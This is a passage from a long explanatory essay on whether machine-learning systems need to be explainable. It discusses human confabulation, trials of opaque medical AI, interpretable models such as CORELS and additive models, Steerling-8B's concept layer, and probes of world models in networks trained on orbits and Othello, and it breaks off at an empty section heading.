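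Some of the evidence comes from the same experiments that reveal confabulation. When researchers later showed participants the two faces again, those who had defended the swapped face chose it. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the false rating and argued for it, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

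A separate program that explains a network's outputs does not change the network. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while the explaining program cites age, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters adds that much expert intuition began as explicit instruction. A doctor who can no longer say why a case looks serious may once have learned the reasons in training, where teachers could correct them.

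Commitment affects only later decisions, though. It doesn't help the applicant whom the recruiter rejected for a reason other than the one given, and the experiments show that it can entrench a mistake. Peters does not claim that people are always more transparent than machines. But his argument explains why it is worth questioning people even when their introspection is poor, since others can hold them to their answers. Legal duties to give reasons also depend on this.

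### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, as the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in a 2019 defence of opaque medical AI. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and after decades of use it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Medical theories are much less complete, and careful trials are often more trustworthy than the theories that inspired them.

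Trusting a plausible explanation has sometimes done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers also had reasons to expect beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because participants taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because insisting on a simpler model can lead to deaths when an opaque system diagnoses more accurately.

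A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is the kind of evidence he had in mind. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other group, a deep learning program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and most others went to one, who could see the program's score. Interim results had shown that this reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

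The main question was how many women would develop an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. The trial's results were as follows:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening produced no more false alarms than screening without AI. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was more than 20% worse on this measure. They could rule that out, but they could not show that it was better.

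The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its detection rate would still have been 78%. So most of the improvement comes from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms. Even so, the trial supports using the program in this way. It could save nearly half the reading work without a large loss of safety, and without anyone having to explain how it scores a mammogram.

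The trial tested one program combined with experienced Swedish radiologists, who made the final decisions. It doesn't show how the program would perform alone, or with different equipment or patients. In a 2025 review of the debate over explainability in medicine, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all unexplained medical AI. Software also changes more often than drugs do. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound as it did in an old trial, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version.

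London accepts that evidence has these limits. He wants regulators to approve a system for specified uses, as they approve a drug for specified conditions, to discourage other uses, and to keep checking its accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, object that accuracy in a test is only part of the benefit. Patients don't benefit from an accurate system if clinicians distrust or misread it, so a less accurate one that clinicians understand may produce better care. Trials can also settle which system produces better care, if they measure patient outcomes and not only how well the program classifies images.

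### Warranting a system by its record

London's argument has a more general form in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) extended this idea to computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. According to the paper's "computational reliabilism", people may trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against mathematics and measurements, from testing whether its results hold when the assumptions vary, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

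Durán has since extended the account to algorithms in general. A paper applying it to medicine, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that making a black box partly interpretable doesn't by itself give people enough reason to trust it. Someone who can read a rule still needs evidence that the rule is right, as Norvig's test of "I before E except after C" shows.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justified outputs or freedom from discrimination. They can often pursue those goals directly. An auditor who suspects that a lender's network discriminates can compare its decisions across groups and examine the training data, without reconstructing the computation. Krishnan's argument is convincing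 when someone can specify and measure the goal, but weaker for faults nobody has thought of, because auditors won't know to test for them.

Trained networks also fit the reliabilist account less well than simulations do. A weather simulation starts from stated physical laws, so programmers can check whether the code solves the right equations. A network that predicts disease may have no such equations to check against, and most of the evidence for its reliability has to come from the accuracy of its past predictions.

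A pattern that holds in every recorded observation may still fail elsewhere. Leibniz, writing around 1700, noted that all the peoples known to the ancients had seen day and night alternate within every twenty-four hours. They would have been wrong to conclude that this happened everywhere, because visitors to Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, had seen otherwise. Gillies uses this example to argue against the idea that enough data makes theory unnecessary. Thousands of years of observations would have confirmed the rule, since almost nobody lived where it fails. Astronomy explains why the rule holds in Rome and predicts where it does not. It also links the rule to other evidence, because measurements of tides and pendulums support Newton's theory and so indirectly support what it implies about sunrise.

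Without an explanation of how a system works, people have less guidance about where its track record stops applying. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medicine as a problem when it threatens a model's ability to generalise or the quality of the decisions clinicians make with it. Testing a model in more hospitals helps show whether it generalises, but testers have to guess which differences between hospitals matter.

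Paul Humphreys raises another difficulty, which is that a single error may be serious enough to make people stop trusting a system, even if it barely changes the system's average accuracy. A face recognition system might identify the right suspect almost every time and then lead the police to an innocent person. Human witnesses make this mistake too, but a lawyer can cross-examine them about the light, the distance and how long they saw the face.

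Wood and Rebera think that trained human judgement can make up for some of this. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags a person as a threat, and a security officer who watches the footage sees that the person is unarmed. This safeguard works only if the officer has time to look and the error is one that a person can see. Their suggestion fits the Swedish trial, in which radiologists could look at the same image as the program, much better than it fits a prediction of next year's illness.

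### Cheng's argument that the valuable part has no rules

The defenders so far hold that people can do without explanations. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that for large language models, the foundation models behind today's chatbots, a full explanation is impossible. The proof has six steps:

1. Assume that people can fully explain a large language model.
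2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

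The argument changes the meaning of "expert system" between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 the term covers any readable set of rules that anyone could ever write. The historical evidence in step 4 concerns programs like MYCIN, whose makers got their rules by interviewing specialists. The weakness of those programs shows how little specialists could put into words, which is Polanyi's paradox, and how much work it took to encode even that. It is not evidence about rules that nobody had found. Readable rules don't have to come from interviews. In Breiman's decision tree for detecting chlorine, an algorithm chose and arranged the questions. A tree for one chemical task is much simpler than a language model, but it shows that we can't judge what readable rules can do from the record of hand-written systems.

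Cheng also argues that the obstacle is one of principle. In a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and each of these affects the others. Cheng maintains that no number of discrete if-then rules can express variables that depend on one another continuously.

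But people can state rules for such variables in mathematics. Every planet pulls on every other, and each pull changes as the planets move, yet Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. Neural networks don't support the claim either. The digit reader is equivalent to a list of if-then rules, one for each of its linear regions. Only the list's length stops people from reading it, but Cheng explicitly rejects the idea that knowledge is tacit because there is too much of it to write down.

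Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model could not explain itself. The theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove, but it doesn't prevent them from describing themselves. Gödel's proof works by encoding statements about a system's formulas within the system.

Readable rules might not cover everything a model does but still cover most of its valuable abilities. Language models can add, for example, and schoolchildren learn addition from stated rules. The rules may leave out a model's errors and quirks as well as its best work. Cheng sees value in partial explanations, which can reduce dangerous blind spots. Cheng also recommends limiting a model's permissions rather than relying on its good behaviour, which is sensible whether or not the proof succeeds.

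Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. A short set of rules that imitates a large network will therefore sometimes decide differently from the network. The theorem doesn't establish how many of those differences matter, or whether the network is right when they occur. For some tasks, a short set of rules may perform almost as well as the network, and the only way to find out is to build one and compare the two.

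## The case for building models whose rules can be read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should replace the opaque models they use for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to them. Tools such as LIME and SHAP only approximate an opaque model, and if an approximation matched it everywhere, nobody would need the original. Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models, which engineers build so that people can read the computation that produces each output.

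### A rule list for predicting arrests

One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a much shorter rule list. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies:

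1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The list also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is, and allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

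A readable rule can still be unfair. This one predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. But a defendant's lawyer can see that and object.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them unseen, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute. No expert had to put the rules into words, as MYCIN's experts did.

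COMPAS is a weak stand-in for deep learning, however. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The example shows that a short public rule can match a secret formula, but not that one can match a neural network.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

The Rashomon effect occurs when many models fit the same data about equally well. Breiman used it to argue against trusting any single readable formula, but Rudin argues that a readable formula probably exists in such cases, because some of the many models are likely to be simple.

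The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest error that any model of its class achieves. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove that under certain assumptions this set includes a model from a simpler class. The set has to be large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar functions, and the simpler class has to include a close match for each complicated function. For instance, a smooth curve can run close to one with many small wiggles. If the data cannot separate the two, the smooth curve predicts about as well.

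The set of models that perform about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can end up differently. Semenova and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Complicated models then fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases, so analysts switch to a simpler class. Within that class, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

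Reoffending, loan defaults and many medical outcomes are noisy in this sense, but object recognition is not, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language for this reason. Analysts can roughly tell which kind of problem they have before searching for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

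The theorem guarantees a simpler model, but people may still be unable to read it. Breiman's objection also still holds, because several readable models may fit the data equally well but emphasise different variables. A readable model accurately shows how it reaches its predictions, but it may not show what causes the disease or the crime. Rudin agrees, and recommends studying causes by other methods.

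### Additive models and the asthma rule

Many problems need more flexibility than a few if-then rules allow. A generalised additive model provides it by adding up a separate contribution from each input:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is the outcome, for example 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and E[y] is its expected value, in this case the probability of death. The function g converts this probability, p, to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant b0 sets the starting level. Each f is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. People can read the curves one at a time because each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs.

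*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why readable rules matter in medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

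Another system in the project, less accurate but readable, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions could have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

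The networks had learned from similar records, so they had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression and accepted the lower accuracy.

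A test on held-out records would not have exposed the asthma rule. The asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so the rule made the predictions about them more accurate. Past accuracy alone is therefore not a safe basis for approving a system. A clinical trial that used the model to decide admissions might have revealed the mistake, but only after some patients had been harmed.

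Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 single-input terms and ten for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees. The asthma rule appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw without changing the model's other graphs. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

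Whether such a term is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model suits a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent tests on tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning, mostly support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, and the additive model had the highest average AUC. However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reported a drawback.

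| Source | Task | AUC of opaque model | AUC of additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Readmission to hospital | 0.784 | 0.783 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | Average of 40 datasets | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Comparison with a black box | 0.917 | 0.900 |

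The gap in the last row means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque model correctly ranks about 17 more. That difference would matter in some uses.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an additive model with four opaque models for heart disease screening. The additive model scored 0.843, and the opaque models scored between 0.843 and 0.844. One of the opaque models, a foundation model for tabular data, took about 19 minutes to process data on 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

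Some readable models are much more accurate than others. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, the simplest readable method, scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a decision tree, also readable, scored 0.93 and boosted trees scored 0.97. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a general conflict between accuracy and simplicity because he compared forests with straight-line formulas and with trees from a 1984 algorithm that did not search for the best possible tree. Still, readability comes in degrees, and the more compact models in the 40-dataset comparison trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

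*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to produce very compact models take significantly longer to train. Rudin acknowledges that good readable models take more expertise to build, and that many organisations don't have it.

Being able to read a model can help people improve it. When Rudin's team was predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms it tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

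Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should ban an opaque model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The weaker version fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies from task to task and developers can measure it. A ban would also have to define "equally accurate", which is hard when scores are as close as 0.900 and 0.917.

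### Whether readers can use what they read

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that a model may be clear to its developers but opaque to doctors or patients. For example, 91% of patients in the pneumonia model's records had a heart rate of zero, because staff entered zero when the rate was normal or they had not measured it. A reader who didn't know this would badly misread the heart-rate graph. Heart rate is one of 56 terms in the complete model, although Rudin herself cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once.

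Readers also need to know enough to recognise a bad rule. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. A false rule that matched their expectations would have been much easier to miss, as surgeons' long faith in radical mastectomy suggests. Readable rules give experts a chance to catch mistakes, but researchers need to test separately how often experts catch them.

### Named concepts for images

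An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, deal with this by working in two stages:

input → named concepts → output

A network for mammograms might first estimate whether a mass is present, whether its edge is irregular and whether there are calcium deposits. A weighted sum of these estimates would then give the risk of cancer. Training requires examples labelled with these features as well as the final answer, and it penalises errors in both. If a radiologist sees that the network has wrongly identified an edge as irregular, she can correct that estimate and see how the risk changes.

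The stage that turns pixels into concepts is still an opaque network, and its concept scores can carry more information than the concept names suggest. Researchers call this leakage. For example, the network might score "irregular edge" at 0.71 for images from one hospital and 0.74 for images from another. If cancer is more common at the second hospital, the final stage can use that difference, and the "irregular edge" score then partly encodes the hospital. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as occurring when a concept estimate carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In another kind, the estimate of one concept carries extra information about a different concept.

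*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage undermines the radiologist's correction as well as her understanding. Good accuracy does not rule out leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can keep its accuracy with enough randomly chosen, meaningless "concepts". Low measured leakage can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs had almost no leakage, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

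### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a Californian start-up, has applied the same idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for the company, which also offers the model to users through a product called Clarity, and they designed most of the interpretability measures they report.

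A language model turns the text it has received into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. From this it computes a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that could fill a given position. Steerling's concept layer comes between these two steps and rewrites the hidden state h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, combines directions for 33,732 named concepts, each weighted by how active it is. The second, u, does the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder, ε, is what the first two leave out. Since each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

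To build the library, the company had another language model tag 44 million short passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. To test a sample of the names, the company showed annotators only the words most strongly associated with each concept. In 55% of responses, annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable idea. For 34 concepts, annotators also rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts. These results are good evidence that the names suit the passages, but they don't show whether someone can use the names to predict what the model will do.

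The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. For a library of fixed size, that share would fall below 1% in the largest models. The company trained smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure its effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow, while their measures of interpretability improve. The trend is encouraging but uncertain, because the layer made up about 89% of the smallest models, which distorted the comparison at that end, and some of the fitted values have very wide margins of error.

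Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. It beat two of the six and trailed the best by almost 16 points. The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions, when Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the concept layer from that of less training. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's best models are far ahead of all of them.

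The remainder ε is a bigger problem for the claim of interpretability. Because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the sum always equals the original hidden state, even if the concepts contribute almost nothing. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped part of the remainder during training to make the model rely on it less. They considered removing it altogether, but the model became noticeably less capable without it. By their measure, concepts account for about 88% of the scores in the base model. But that measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it does not show how much the named ones contribute.

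Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contribution the layer shows for this concept would be accurate, but the name "sports" would leave out gender.

People can also use the concepts to steer the model, by adding a concept's direction to its internal activity. In early tests, this brought out the chosen concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength until the company trained the model to respond. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction in ordinary language models that steered towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A direction might also lack one stable meaning in Steerling's earlier layers, where steering begins,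 because the model's arithmetic is exact only from the concept layer onwards.

Those earlier layers contain most of the other 96% of the parameters, and they determine which concepts become active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A list of active concepts may show a user that "contract law" and "formal tone" made a particular word more likely. This is more explanation than users get from most language models, but it is not a stated rule, because nobody could apply it to a new case.

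Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects to Rudin's advice on the grounds that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He would let the language model read the documents but have a readable model make the decision. To decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, the language model would extract facts such as income, employment and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then work out the result. An applicant could dispute a particular fact or link. Leonelli has not yet tested this design at scale, and he calls the step from ordinary language to fixed variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, for example, the network will use the wrong income.

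## Do trained networks learn the rules behind the skill?

A trained network contains no stated rule, but it might still compute its answers using the rule that generates the data, in a form nobody can read. If so, researchers could in principle extract the rule, and the skill should carry over to every case the rule covers. If the network has learned only patterns that happen to hold in its training data, it contains no such rule to extract.

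Researchers can best test whether a network has learned the rules when they already know those rules, as with orbits and board games. They look for a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws that generate the data.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His model predicted their positions very well, but it applied only to orbits and didn't explain why they are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation, F = G m₁m₂/r², explains the ellipses and also applies beyond orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

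They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. Because transformers usually work with tokens, the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The training data totaled 20 billion tokens.

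The network's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, assuming that each planet stays where it is gave an average squared error about 6,000 times larger than the network's.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. For comparison, they gave a much simpler method the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities in each system. This method looked up the two most similar labelled cases and predicted the forces well. The labels were therefore sufficient for a method that compared cases by the right quantities.

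To find out what law the network's answers followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Their search could combine addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so it could have found Newton's formula. They fine-tuned the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and ran the search on five samples of its predictions. For the simple method, the search found m₁m₂/r² all five times. For the network, it found five different formulas, including these two:

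F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five leave out the distance between the star and the planet, and none includes the distance and both masses.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits well. So the results are better evidence that the network's force predictions follow no simple law than that the network stores five laws.

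The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the network, because the simple method had the masses and the network did not. The force on a light planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so no learner could infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two labelled points from each test system to the training data. Missing masses can't explain the failure in our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces so that each planet's mass dropped out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, so that both bodies move noticeably. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

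The researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a smaller version of the test. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, labelled only as "outcomes". Only the distance changes within one system, so anyone who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could calculate the rest from a single value. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law appears many times in their training data, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. The result may not hold for today's models, which are much more capable.

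### The inductive bias probe

A network might have learned the state of a solar system and still predict forces poorly, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines how a network extends a few examples to new cases, which reveals the network's inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favor answers that depend on that model's states.

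The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. They invent a task whose answers depend only on the state. For Othello, they label each board 0 or 1 at random, but always give a board the same label, whatever order of moves led to it.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this task.
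4. They record the copy's answers for inputs outside those examples.
5. They repeat this with 100 invented tasks, starting from a fresh copy each time, and compare the answers.

Two scores summarise the comparison:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Here P is a probability across pairs of inputs and invented tasks. A network that answered 0 to everything would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish one state from another, so judging a network requires both scores. The researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

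The states of a solar system vary continuously, so for orbits the probe measures how far apart the network's answers are for two inputs. It then compares that distance with the distance between the answers of a learner that has the true state. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers also tested a much simpler world, in which each token moves a marker left or right along a line of two to five positions, or leaves it in place. The only rule is that the marker can't go past the ends. On the five-position line, all five types of network they trained predicted a legal move every time. Their probe scores were high for short lines and fell as the line grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence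 one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Networks that predict legal moves equally well can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned about the underlying states.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), however, argues that invasive tests such as fine-tuning change the network and might damage the knowledge they are supposed to reveal.

### The board inside the Othello network

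Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player needs to know the current board to tell which moves are legal.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of OthelloGPT, a transformer they had trained on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It still predicted legal moves accurately when they removed large parts of the game tree from the training data, so it wasn't just remembering games.

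Li's team then trained a probe, in this case a small separate network, to work out the board position from OthelloGPT's internal activity. Freeborn reports that the probe was wrong about as few as 2% of squares, and that the same method failed on a network with random weights. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a weighted sum of the activity is enough to recover the board position if the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

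A probe can find information that a network never uses. Li's team therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe detected a different board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the actual one. It did so even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Those edits are strong evidence that OthelloGPT has a model of the board and uses it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues' results for their own Othello transformer are more mixed. They compared a network that had first learned to predict moves with one that started the new tasks from random weights:

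| Test | Random start | Trained on moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: respecting state | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Probe: distinguishing state | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs on the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

As measured by the probe, learning to play Othello didn't help the transformer treat the board as the state, and it made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. But it helped the transformer a lot in answering three practical questions about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that the types of network with better probe scores also tended to answer these questions better. Still, the transformer's improvement on the questions is hard to explain if it learned nothing about the board.

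The researchers suggest that their networks group together boards that have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Predicting moves requires only enough of the board to tell which moves are legal, so training does not reward a network for learning the rest.

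A network can also use a world model for some predictions and rougher methods for others. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes this point about Othello, where researchers have found brittle rules of thumb alongside the model of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that probes of OthelloGPT's activity could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move broke. Yet the probability that the network would make an illegal move rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The rules stay the same throughout the game, and a program that applied them exactly would never make an illegal move.

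What a network learns also depends on its training games. OthelloGPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In an earlier study described by Cao and colleagues, Vafa's team tested a version trained on championship games. This version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Championship players avoid many legal positions, so a network can predict their games well using patterns that fail in the positions they avoid.

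### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

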